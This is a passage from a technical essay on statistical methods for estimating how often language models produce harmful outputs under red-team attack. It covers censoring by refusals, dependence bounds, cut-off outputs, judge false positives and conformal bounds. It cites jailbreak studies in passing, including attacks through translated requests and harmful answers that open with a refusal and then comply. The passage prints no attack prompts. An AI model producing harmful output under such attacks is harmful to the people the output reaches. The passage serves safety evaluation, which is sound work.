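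Assuming that the chance of harm stays constant can fill this gap, and the assumption is reasonable for fresh samples of fixed prompts. The hard prompts would have produced about five harms in their first 5,000 or so attempts, which gives a rough rate of 0.1% per attempt to extend to attempt 100. In a conversation, each turn affects the next, so there is much less reason to extend the hazard of the early turns to the later ones.

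*Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* separates structural violations of positivity from practical ones. A rule that drops every hard prompt is a structural violation, which a larger sample won't fix. A practical violation can occur in a small sample if all the hard prompts drop out by chance, although each had some probability of staying.

Even when some hard prompts remain, a small chance of staying makes the estimate less precise. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, warn that it leads to large weights, a low effective sample size and unstable results. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, about 500 runs remain after attempt 10, but their effective sample size is only about 166. The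 testers would expect about four harms among the retained hard prompts between attempts 11 and 100, and each has a weight of ten.

### Units that look worn

The same problem arises in engineering when a maintenance crew removes a machine part because it looks worn, so nobody learns when it would have failed. If the crew judges wear well, the parts it removes were closer to failure than the ones it left in place. Treating the removals as ordinary censoring would then make the parts appear more durable than they are.

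Roger Cooke's *random signs* model can correct for outcome-dependent stopping in some cases. In the model, as Lindqvist and Skogsrud (2006) explain in *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Wiener Processes*, each part gives some warning before it fails, and the maintenance crew notices the warning with a probability that doesn't depend on when the part would fail. Let X be the time of failure without maintenance and Z the time at which the crew would remove the part. The model requires the event Z < X, in which the crew removes the part before it fails, to be independent of X, but the time of removal can still depend heavily on X.

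Under this assumption, the parts that fail in service are a random sample of all parts, so

P(X ≤ t | the failure is observed) = P(X ≤ t).

Engineers can therefore ignore the removed parts and use only the observed failure times. Dropping refused conversations from a red-team log was a mistake in the earlier calculations, but the same step is correct here because the assumption is different.

Data can rule out the random signs model but can't prove it. Under this model, the crew acts on a warning that comes before failure, so removals must tend to happen earlier than observed failures. More exactly, at every time t, the share of all removals that have happened must exceed the share of all observed failures that have happened.

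Lindqvist and Skogsrud apply the check to radio sets that an airline removed from its aircraft. The workshop confirmed 218 failures and found that another 107 sets had not failed. A further 44 sets reached 630 hours, the limit at which the airline removed every set. The condition appears to hold after the first 100 hours but is uncertain before that. They then fit a model in which wear drifts randomly upwards. When wear reaches a warning level, the crew either notices and removes the set, or misses the warning and the set runs until wear reaches the failure level. They estimate that the crew has a 32% chance of noticing and that the warning level is about 84% of the failure level.

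A language model would fit this description if it closed conversations when it detected that harm was near, and detected an attack due to succeed at turn 3 as often as one due to succeed at turn 30. The log of 1,000 conversations fails the check because refusals generally come no earlier than harms. The model closes 10% of open conversations at every turn, including the first.

### Why the log can't show independence

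We can't use the observed endings to test whether refusals and harms are related, so we can't rely on such a test to decide whether to use the ordinary method. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that for any observed pattern of endings, some model with independent times produces exactly the same pattern.

The proof builds that model. It is simplest to follow for a log with two endings, harm and refusal. At turn t, let h_A(t) be the observed hazard of harm and h_R(t) the observed hazard of refusal. Now imagine two unrelated lotteries at each turn:

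1. Draw for harm, with probability h_A(t).
2. Draw separately for refusal, with probability h_R(t) / [1 − h_A(t)].
3. If both come up on the same turn, record the harm.

Among open conversations, a share h_A(t) ends in harm. The share that ends in refusal is [1 − h_A(t)] × h_R(t) / [1 − h_A(t)], which is h_R(t). The lotteries therefore reproduce both observed hazards at every turn, and they are independent by construction. Nothing in the original log could distinguish it from one generated by these lotteries.

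Tsiatis works in continuous time and with any number of causes of death. Let Q_i(t) be the probability of surviving to time t and later dying of cause i, which researchers can estimate from the data. If the causes were independent, with hazards r_i(t), the rate of deaths from cause i at time t would be

−Q_i′(t) = r_i(t) × P(survival to t).

Everyone who survives to t later dies of something, so the probability of survival to t is the sum of all the Q_j(t). Dividing by it gives

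r_i(t) = −Q_i′(t) / [Q_1(t) + … + Q_k(t)].

Everything on the right-hand side can be estimated, so some set of independent hazards always fits the data. These are the cause-specific hazards, and the Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve they imply for one cause alone. A good fit between an independent model and the observed deaths is therefore not evidence of independence, although Tsiatis notes that researchers often expressed satisfaction with such a fit.

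The resulting error can be large. In an example from the proof, the chance that death from cause 1 would come after time t₁ and death from cause 2 after time t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

If cause 2 were removed, 37% of individuals would survive past time 10. An analyst with unlimited data on the observed deaths who assumed independence would calculate 14%.

Recorded features of the runs can help correct for stopping that depends on the outcome. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which such features make it possible to recover the distribution of the time to a harmful output in two standard families of models. One is the proportional hazards family, which includes the Cox model. The correction then relies partly on the features and partly on the assumed form of the model, which may be wrong for refusals.

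### Bounds without an assumption

Without any assumption about dependence, we can still say something about the net risk. Arthur Peterson published the bounds in 1976. If a competing event were removed, every observed harm would still have happened, so the net risk is at least the cumulative incidence. At the other extreme, every run that ended in the competing event would have gone on to produce harm in time. With T_A as the time to harm A without terminating refusals, this gives

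F_A(t) ≤ P(T_A ≤ t) ≤ F_A(t) + F_R(t),

where F_A and F_R are the cumulative incidences of harm A and refusal.

In the log, 1.3% of conversations produced harm A within ten turns and 63.6% ended in a refusal. If the model could no longer close conversations, the risk of harm A by turn 10 could be anywhere from 1.3%, if none of the 636 closed conversations would have produced harm A by then, to about 65%, if all of them would have. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of about 2% is one possibility within this range.

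*A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) tightens the upper bound for times measured in whole steps. If a refusal at turn 10 can only prevent harm from turn 11 onwards, the conversations that closed at turn 10 can't add to the risk by turn 10. Removing them lowers the upper bound to about 61%. Bedford and Meilijson also point out that some curves between the bounds are impossible. The closed conversations can only add harms over time, so the gap between the net risk and the cumulative incidence can never shrink.

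Sampling more conversations of the same kind would make both ends of the range more precise but would not narrow it. The width of the range equals the share of conversations that the model closed, so the bounds are least informative for the models that refuse most. For the version that closes 30% of open conversations at each turn, the range is 0.6% to 96%.

Assuming a shape for the curve can narrow the range. In the log, 0.2% of conversations produce harm A on the first turn. If the hazard without refusals were the same at every turn, it would be at least 0.2%, and the risk by turn 10 would be at least 2.0%. This rules out the low end of the range but leaves the high end mostly unchanged.

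*Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* applies bounds to a public health question. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, when President Nixon declared war on the disease, while the death rate from heart disease fell dramatically. Some people saved by better heart care may have been especially likely to develop cancer, which would hide progress against cancer in the death rates. Closing fewer conversations could likewise raise a model's harm rate.

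### Assuming a degree of dependence

Between assuming independence and assuming nothing, an analyst can assume a particular strength of dependence and see how the answer changes. The usual tool is a *copula*, a function that joins two separate survival curves into a joint probability:

P(T_A > t and T_R > s) = C(S_A(t), S_R(s)).

S_A is the survival curve for harm if nothing else could end a run, and S_R is the same curve for the competing event. We can't determine C from the log, for the reason Tsiatis proved. But *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1996) shows that if we know C, we can recover both curves from the observed endings. Deresa, a statistician at KU Leuven, traces this method, called the *copula-graphic estimator*, to a paper Zheng and Klein published in 1995.

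It is easiest to follow for a common class of copulas called Archimedean, for which a known function φ satisfies

φ(share still open at t) = φ(S_A(t)) + φ(S_R(t)).

The estimator starts with both curves at 100% and goes through the runs in the order they ended. When a run ends in harm, the share of runs still open falls and S_R doesn't change, so the equation can be solved for the new value of S_A. When a run ends in a refusal, S_A doesn't change and the equation is solved for S_R instead. If φ is minus the logarithm, the two times are independent and the result is the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

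Analysts usually describe the strength of dependence with *Kendall's tau*. For two runs chosen at random, tau is the probability that the run with the earlier refusal time also has the earlier harm time, minus the probability that it doesn't. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, and a tau of 0.5 means that refusal times and harm times put the two runs in the same order for 75% of pairs.

The table shows the risk of harm A by turn 10 if neither refusals nor harm B could end a conversation, estimated from the log using two standard families of copulas. The calculation groups refusals with harm B so that there are only two types of ending.

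| Kendall's tau | Clayton copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.3% | Not available |
| −0.5 | 1.5% | Not available |
| 0 (independence) | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |

The figure for independence is 2.1% here rather than 2.0% because the calculation treats time as continuous. The two extremes match Peterson's bounds for this question. Between those extremes, the choice of family can matter as much as the choice of tau. At a tau of 0.5, one family gives twice the risk of the other, and we cannot tell from the log which to use. Plečko acknowledges the choice of family as a limitation of the method.

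Plečko also adapts the estimator to data in which both types of ending can occur in the same time step, as they usually do when the step is a whole turn. Their order is then unknown. Each curve therefore has two limits, one found by assuming that all the harms came first and the other by assuming that all the refusals did. Plečko uses the midpoint and continues from there. The gap between the limits disappears as the steps become shorter.

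For death and readmission to intensive care, Plečko assumes a positive tau and reports results for values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. For refusals, tau could be positive or negative. A hostile conversation may lead to both an early refusal and an early harm, which makes tau positive and the net risk higher than 2%. But a model may also refuse soonest on the topics where its safety training is strongest. Those conversations would have taken a long time to produce harm, so tau would be negative and the net risk lower than 2%. Both effects seem plausible, so a red team that reports a single value of tau should explain why it chose that sign.

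### Continuing a random sample of runs

A red team that controls the system can randomize whether conversations stop, instead of assuming that unrecorded facts don't affect stopping. When the model tries to close a conversation, the system closes it with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps it open so the attacker can continue to turn 10. Each continued conversation then gets a weight of 10. The testers know this weight exactly because they set the probability, and unrecorded facts can't influence the random draw.

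Of the 636 conversations that ended in a refusal, about 64 would continue. Suppose 3 of the 64 produced harm A by turn 10. Applying that 4.7% rate to all 636 adds about 3.0 percentage points to the 1.3% already observed, for a net risk of 4.3%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 out of 64 is 1.0% to 13.1%, which puts the net risk between 1.9% and 9.6%, ignoring sampling error in the other figures. Without the experiment, the range is 1.3% to 65%. The experiment would add at most about 350 turns to the 6,357 in the original log.

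The continued conversations also have to stay open through any later refusals. If the model could close them at the second attempt, the testers would again have to guess what would have happened next.

The experiment measures a changed system, and there are several ways to change it:

- *Leave the refusal in the conversation and let the attacker reply.* The model then reads its own refusal at every later turn, which may make it firmer. The attacker also learns what triggered the refusal.
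- *Delete the refusal and sample again until the model answers.* This keeps only outputs in which the model went along with the request, so it probably gives a higher risk.
- *Remove the closing feature from randomly chosen conversations at the start.* This comes closest to a product without the feature, but it may alter the model's behaviour from the first turn, as the option to flag a task may have done for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench.

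These versions answer different questions, so testers need to choose one before they start and describe it in the report. Drawing the random number only when a refusal occurs keeps all conversations alike until then, as long as neither the model nor the attacker knows about the draw. Testers who remove the feature at the start can look for side effects by comparing the two groups' hazard of harm on the first turn.

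Outside testers usually can't override a provider's decision to close a conversation or suspend an account, so they need the developer's cooperation to run the experiment. The experiment also prolongs conversations that a safeguard would have stopped. If the model can use tools, the testers should run it in an isolated environment where a successful attack does no damage.

The experiment is much simpler when testers, rather than the model, do the stopping, because continuing to sample a fixed prompt in fresh conversations doesn't change the model. A team that wants to drop prompts that seem unlikely to produce a harmful output can keep sampling a random tenth of them and give each a weight of 10. This method recovered the 36% in the earlier example. It avoids most of the extra sampling and keeps every kind of prompt in the data.

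## Handling cut-off outputs and wrong verdicts

Most calculations so far assume that every attempt has a complete output and a correct label. But a token limit can stop an answer before it reaches the harmful part, and a judge can label a harmless answer harmful. When harm is rare, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand can make the estimate almost useless.

### Two meanings of "truncated"

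Papers on language models often call an output truncated when it stops at a token limit, but in statistics, truncation means that some units never enter the data.

*Prediction of remaining life of power transformers* (Hong, Meeker and McCalley, 2009) deals with the statistical kind of truncation. An energy company wanted to know how long its transformers would last, but its careful records began only in 1980. A transformer installed in 1960 that failed in 1975 was missing from the data, while one still running in 1980 was included. The old transformers on record were therefore the durable ones, and an analyst who ignored this would overestimate how long transformers last. The solution is to count each transformer only from the age at which it came under observation. One installed in 1960 enters the calculation at age 20 and contributes nothing to the estimated hazard at age 15.

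If a red-team log keeps only flagged runs, testers can't divide the number of harms by the total number of attempts, because the attempts in the other runs are missing. The flagged runs alone provide very little information about the rate, because their average time to harm is close to half the cap whenever harm is rare. With a cap of 100 attempts per run, testers would need about 6,000 flagged runs to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 10,000. Keeping a count of all runs and attempts is much easier, even if the transcripts are deleted.

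### Censoring inside an output

A cut-off output leaves a record, so it is a case of censoring. Time is measured in tokens, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. An output that finishes harmlessly has ended in a competing event.

Suppose testers sample 1,000 outputs, each capped at 500 tokens. Twenty become harmful, 680 finish harmlessly and 300 reach the cap without becoming harmful. Scoring those 300 as safe gives a harm rate of 2%. This is correct for the first 500 tokens, but the rate for complete answers could be from 2% to 32%.

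When time is measured in tokens, a fixed output limit is administrative censoring, because it applies at the same token whatever the text contains. Problems arise when analysts assume that the unfinished outputs would have turned out like the finished ones. Refusals are usually short and detailed instructions are long, so the outputs that reach the limit may be the most dangerous.

The extra length of harmful answers seems to depend on the attack. *HauntAttack* (2025) compared average length and risk scores across the DeepSeek-R1 series. Stronger models often wrote longer answers and scored higher on risk under several of the paper's own attack templates, but under some older attacks they generally scored lower and sometimes wrote less.

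Dropping the cut-off outputs has the same flaw as assuming they resemble the rest, and it can also distort comparisons between models. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, excluded every output that reached its limit of 7,168 tokens. This removed 12–13% of the outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. In a test of harm, the same rule would mean comparing only the shorter answers from one model with all the answers from the others.

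A filter that halts an output because the text is becoming harmful causes informative censoring when testers want to estimate what the model would write without the filter. The halted outputs were the most likely to become harmful, so testers need the withheld text or a separate test with the filter switched off.

Scoring cut-off outputs as safe also lengthens the measured time to harm. If the length limit cuts off the harmful part of 30% of harmful outputs, the measured hazard is 70% of the true one, and the median time to harm appears about 43% longer.

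### How much the limit matters in practice

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of tokens generated could change attack success rates by up to 30% under an earlier metric that matched fixed phrases. They standardised the limit at 512 tokens. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reported that the field still had no consistent standard and recommended judging the full response, up to where the model ends its turn.

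The direction of the error depends on the judge. If the judge counts an attack as successful whenever the output contains no refusal phrase, cutting the output short can only raise the measured success rate. If the judge looks for harmful content, cutting the output short will usually lower it.

More recent measurements suggest that the token limit matters less with judges that assess content. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested limits from 256 to 4,096 tokens on 15 models and found little change in the average success rate, which was highest at 2,048. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reran three judge models on the first 256 tokens of 97,828 responses generated with a 512-token limit, and few labels changed. Labels from phrase matching changed more, mainly because some refusal phrases appeared only after token 256.

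This is reassuring for attacks that succeed often, but less so for rare harms. A change in one label per thousand is small beside a 40% success rate but ten times a rate of 1 in 10,000. A short limit may also hide harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of those then supplied what the attacker wanted. If the limit had cut those outputs off after the opening, a judge would not have seen the harmful part.

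Some researchers adapt the judge's instructions to the token limit. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) capped outputs at 384 tokens and told the judge to count even an incomplete attempt to help as harmful. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) used a judge to check whether outputs cut at 150 tokens were valid answers. It told the judge to accept an answer that stopped mid-sentence after real content, but to reject one that had only announced a tutorial. Both rules make the verdict less sensitive to the cut. Zhou and Wang's rule also changes the event being timed, since a model that starts to comply may never produce usable instructions.

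### Finishing a sample of the outputs

The best remedy is to continue a random sample of the cut-off outputs from where they stopped. In the example with 300 unfinished outputs, suppose testers continue 60 chosen at random and 6 become harmful. Applying that 10% to all 300 adds 3 percentage points to the observed 2%, for a total of 5%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 6 out of 60 is 3.8% to 20.5%, which puts the total between 3.1% and 8.2%, ignoring sampling error in the other figures. Without the extra sampling, the range was 2% to 32%.

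Testers can continue a cut-off output only if the system lets them supply the start of the model's answer. If they can only resend the prompt, they get a new output that may be much shorter than the old one. In that case, they should draw the sample from all the attempts, not just the cut-off ones, and estimate the rate at the longer limit directly.

An even simpler method is to use a long limit from the start and apply the shorter one afterwards, which shows the effect of the limit on the same outputs. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding ability, did this with Qwen3.8-27B. The model scored 70.0 with a limit of 250,000 tokens, 3.2 points higher than with a limit of 128,000.

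If no further sampling is possible, testers can report bounds. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of cut-off outputs by the difference in pass rates between cut-off and finished outputs, and treats the product as an upper bound on the error. The product is useful for finding models that need a longer limit, but the error can be larger. Suppose 10% of outputs reach the limit, and the judge flags 2% of those and 1% of the rest. The product is 0.1 percentage points, which is how far the overall rate would move if the cut-off outputs had the same rate as the finished ones. If every cut-off output would have become harmful, the overall rate would rise from 1.1% to 10.9%.

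### When most flags are false

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of harm per attempt is p, the judge flags outputs at the rate

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

If a model produces harm once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts yield 10 harmful outputs. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 9 of them, along with about 100 of the 99,990 harmless outputs. The observed rate is therefore about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false.

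| True rate of harm | Observed rate of flags | Share of flags that are false | Median attempts to first harm | Median attempts to first flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.1% | 1% | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 10% | 69 | 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 53% | 693 | 365 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 92% | about 6,900 | about 640 |
| Never | 0.10% | 100% | None | about 690 |

When the true rate of harm is 1 in 100, the observed rate is right only because missed harms and false flags happen to cancel out. As the true rate falls, false flags come to outnumber correct ones. The median time to the first flag is about 640 attempts for a model that produces harm once in 10,000 attempts and about 690 for a model that never does, so the two are hard to tell apart from a log of flags.

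Many judges in use are probably less specific than this one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of harmless prompts as successes if it scored 50 attempts on each, assuming independent errors. The judge in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* agreed with the reference labels 94.17% of the time. That figure combines false positives and false negatives, but if the judge's specificity were also 94%, it would flag at least one of 50 harmless outputs 95% of the time. Judge errors had a limited effect on that study because requests succeeded 44% of the time on average even without a jailbreak, but the same judge would be useless for measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000.

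Nguyen and colleagues also show that the success rate under repeated sampling depends heavily on the judge. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each and counted a request as successful if at least one output was judged harmful. The success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a Qwen3 model that graded the answers. One of the researchers read the outputs informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the harmless outputs that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request.

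A judge's error rates also vary with the kind of output. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, the attack's measured success rate was 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with the Qwen3 grader. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses had only translated the request back into English. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked judge models which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift the judges' preferences by up to 98%. A specificity measured on one attack may therefore be badly wrong for another.

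### Stopping at a false flag

False flags cause a further problem if each run stops at its first flag, because a harmful output that would have come later never appears in the log. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ended each conversation as soon as at least two of three judges scored a response 4 or 5 out of 5. Four of the 15 conversations ended this way, three of them on the first turn. All three judges gave those three responses the highest score, so the flags were probably correct. But if one was wrong, the real time to harm can't be recovered, because the log has no later turns.

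With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cap of 1,000 attempts, 9.5% of runs would produce a harmful output. The judge from the table would flag an output in 66% of runs, but people who later checked every flag would confirm harm in only 5.5% of all runs. Harms the judge missed explain less than a quarter of the shortfall, and the rest comes from runs that stopped at a false flag.

Testers can prevent this by having a person check each flag before the run ends and continuing the run if the flag is false. If they have already stopped, they can treat the run as censored at the false flag. For fresh samples of a fixed prompt, this gives a rate of about 0.00009 per attempt, which then needs correcting only for missed harms. In a conversation, the censoring may be informative, because text that triggers a false flag may be close to real harm.

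### Correcting the rate by calculation

If the judge's error rates are known, testers can solve the equation for the flag rate to get p:

p̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns the observed 0.00109 back into 0.0001.

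The correction works well when harm is common, but when harm is rare it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and the result is mostly noise. Among the 109 flags expected in 100,000 attempts, only 9 are genuine, while chance typically moves the total by about 10 in either direction. The estimate of p is negative about 18% of the time, even if the testers know the error rates exactly. Replacing a negative estimate with zero makes it look sensible but adds no information.

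In practice, testers have to estimate the specificity, and a small error can greatly distort the corrected rate. If they estimate 99.95% when the true value is 99.9%, the corrected rate is 0.00066, nearly seven times the true rate. If they estimate 99.89%, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, a margin as large as the true rate of harm, would take about 380,000 outputs that are known to be harmless and resemble the ones in the test.

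### Having people check the verdicts

For rare harms, it is better to have people read every flagged output. In the example, they would read 109 outputs instead of 100,000 and remove the false flags without needing to know the specificity.

Large clinical trials use a similar procedure called *endpoint adjudication*. Doctors at each hospital report possible heart attacks or strokes, and a committee of specialists decides which ones meet a written definition. The committee usually doesn't know which treatment the patient received, so its expectations can't favour one group. Red-teamers comparing two models can likewise hide which model wrote each output. *SafeStart* (2026) studied whether a cheaper way of running a model made it less safe. Two annotators labelled 587 responses without knowing which version had produced them, and they agreed on 97.3%. This shows that the definition was clear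 enough to apply consistently, although two people can still make the same mistake.

Franco used a panel of five judge models instead of people. An automated scorer flagged possible jailbreaks during the attacks, and a flag counted only if at least four of the five judges confirmed it. The share of flags confirmed this way ranged from 15.5% in one set of attacks to 93.8% in another, so an uncorrected comparison of those two sets would have been off by a factor of six. The panel is far cheaper than human review, but its models may make the same mistakes, and Franco acknowledges that nobody has checked its verdicts at scale. Both human and model reviewers need to read the whole output, not just its opening.

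The panel saw only the outputs that the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false flags but not find harms the scorer missed. Clinical committees have the same limitation if they review only the events that hospitals report. Some trials therefore also search laboratory results for signs of unreported heart attacks.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged outputs, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, reveals little when harms are rare. In the example, only one of the 99,891 unflagged outputs is harmful. Reading 1,000 of them would find it 1% of the time, and finding nothing would show only that the rate among unflagged outputs is below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate of harm. If the judge gives graded scores, testers can do better by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results, as they would for runs that stop early.

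Evaluators can also measure the judge's sensitivity separately, on outputs already known to be harmful. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 such outputs, which gives a 95% interval for its sensitivity of 82% to 95%. Dividing the confirmed rate of 0.00009 by the ends of this interval gives a true rate between 0.000095 and 0.00011, before allowing for chance in the 9 confirmed harms. An error in the sensitivity therefore changes the estimate much less than an error in the specificity. But if the harmful outputs in the log are subtler than the known ones, the judge will miss more of them, and the true rate will be higher than estimated.

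## Allocating a sampling budget and calibrating a lower bound

A red team chooses its own sampling caps. If it draws them at random, it knows the exact probability that a run was long enough to be useful, so it doesn't have to estimate the weights for early stopping. Doctors do have to estimate how likely each patient was to drop out, because they can't choose when a patient moves away.

Davidov and colleagues use this control to calculate a *lower predictive bound* for each new prompt. The time to harm is at least this number of attempts with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a prompt with a known harm rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the highest valid 90% bound is 106, because the chance of harm within the first 105 attempts is just under 10%. The bound covers only 105 harmless outputs because the harm may come on attempt 106. A 90% bound is cautious, since the median time to harm for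 the same prompt is 693 attempts.

Nobody knows the harm rate of a new prompt, so the bound has to come from a prediction that testers have checked on other prompts. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use held-out data for this check and adjust a model's predictions until they hold as often as the user requires, even if the model is poor.

### Long runs on a random sample of prompts

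Suppose the budget allows 50 attempts per prompt on average. If every prompt has a cap of 50, the testers can't tell from the log whether any of them would have lasted 500 attempts. With the same budget, they could instead give 500 attempts to a random tenth of the prompts and none to the rest. Each sampled prompt would then have a weight of 10.

Candès and colleagues point out that a valid lower bound on the censored times is also valid for the real times, because a censored time is never later than the real one. This bound is easier to get, but it may reflect the caps more than the prompts. They therefore calibrated only on cases with long censoring times, reweighted to represent the others. Gui and colleagues made the cutoff for "long" adaptive, and Davidov and colleagues simplified the adaptive method for caps that the testers set themselves.

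### Calibration step by step

The method needs a random sample of prompts from the population of interest. The testers split this sample into a training set and a calibration set.

1. On the training set, fit a model that predicts quantiles of the time to harm. For prompt x and level τ, the quantile q_τ(x) is the number of attempts within which the model expects a share τ of runs to produce harm.
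2. Draw a cap C_i for each calibration prompt. The draw may depend on the prompt but not on any output.
3. Sample each calibration prompt until the first harmful output or the cap.
4. For each level τ, estimate how often harm comes before the predicted quantile.
5. Choose the highest level at which this estimate, and the estimate at every lower level, is at most α. For a 90% bound, α is 10%.
6. For a new prompt, report the predicted quantile at the chosen level.

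The estimate in step 4 is

α̂(τ) = (1/n) × Σ w_τ(X_i) × 1{T_i < q_τ(X_i) ≤ C_i},

where n is the number of calibration prompts and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A run therefore counts if its cap was long enough to test the predicted quantile and harm came earlier than the quantile. The weight w_τ(X_i) is 1 divided by the probability that the cap would be long enough, which the testers know because they designed the draw.

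Suppose the quantile model predicts harm too late, and harm comes before its 10% quantile on 16% of prompts. The procedure moves to a lower level, perhaps 6%, at which the estimated share of prompts with harm before the quantile is 10%. The bound for a new prompt is the model's 6% quantile, which takes one call to the quantile model and no sampling.

Step 4 uses the cap of every run, including those that produced a harmful output before reaching it. Red-teamers can look these caps up, but much medical data lacks the equivalent, because nobody knows when a patient who died would otherwise have left the study. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) covers that harder case.

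### How much the guarantee promises

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the bound L for a new prompt satisfies

P(T ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ)],

where γ is the largest possible weight. The result holds for any language model, any distribution of prompts and any budget, however bad the quantile model is. The method of Gui and colleagues needs a good estimate of either the quantiles or the censoring probabilities, but here the censoring probabilities are known.

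The term under the square root can be large. The table shows how much of a 90% target remains with 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 5%. The last column gives the standard error of the estimate in step 4 when the true share is 10% and every weight equals the largest weight.

| Largest weight | Guaranteed coverage | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 72.5% | 0.7 points |
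| 30 | 38% | 1.2 points |
| 60 | None | 1.7 points |

In practice, coverage is likely to be much closer to 90% than the middle column suggests, because the theorem allows for the worst case. Still, a bound calibrated with weights of up to 30 does not have "guaranteed 90% coverage". A team that must prove 90% coverage needs a higher target, about 93.3% if every weight is 1.

Severe harms require a target much higher than 90%. If users send each of 1,000 prompts as many times as its 90% bound, about 100 of the prompts may produce harm before reaching the bound. A target such as 99.9% would be more useful, but reducing the square-root term to 0.1 percentage points would require about 21 million calibration prompts, even if every weight equals 1.

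### Dividing the budget between prompts

Large weights weaken the guarantee and make the estimate noisier, so the caps should keep the weights small without exceeding the budget. Davidov and colleagues give each calibration prompt either a full-length run or no run at all:

C_i = f_i with probability π_i, and 0 otherwise.

The length f_i is the smaller of a fixed maximum M and the predicted quantile at a fairly high level, such as 20% for a 90% target. A run of this length can test every level up to 20%. A shorter run could test only the lower levels, and extra attempts would add nothing to the estimate. The maximum M also limits the final bounds, so a bound equal to M means "at least M".

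The variance of the estimate rises with the average weight, if every prompt has the same chance of harm before its predicted quantile. The best probabilities therefore minimise the average of 1/π_i while keeping the expected number of attempts, Σ f_i π_i, within the budget B. This is a convex optimisation problem with a single solution. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

π_i = k/√f_i, with a maximum of 1,

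where k is the constant that uses up the budget. A prompt that needs a run four times as long gets half the probability.

If three prompts have run lengths of 100, 400 and 900 attempts and the total budget is 300 attempts, the expected number of attempts is k × (10 + 20 + 30) = 60k, so k is 5.

| Prompt | Run length f | Probability π | Expected attempts | Weight 1/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 2 |
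| 2 | 400 | 25% | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 900 | 16.7% | 150 | 6 |

The average weight under the optimal allocation is 4. Spending an expected 100 attempts on each prompt would give weights of 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67. Giving all three prompts the same probability would make every weight 4.67. The optimal allocation therefore has the least noise but not the smallest maximum weight, and the theorem uses the maximum. Davidov and colleagues control the maximum through M, since no weight can exceed nM/B, which is 9 in this example.

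With a budget of 720 attempts, the formula would give the first prompt a probability of 1.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, that prompt is certain to be run, and the remaining 620 attempts give the other two prompts probabilities of 62% and 41%.

Suppose the draw with the budget of 300 selects only the second prompt, and its first harmful output comes at attempt 150. If the model gives this prompt a constant chance of harm on each attempt, a 20% quantile of 400 implies a 10% quantile of 189 and an 8% quantile of about 150. The harm therefore counts against every level above about 8%. With a weight of 4 and only three prompts, it raises the estimate at those levels to 4/3, or 133%, which is impossible for a probability. The errors average out only over many prompts.

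The budget also holds on average rather than in every draw. The three prompts could use up to 1,400 attempts, but 31% of the time the draw selects none of the three. With thousands of prompts, the total is close to its expected value, and somewhat smaller when harmful outputs end sampling early.

### Tests on synthetic and real prompts

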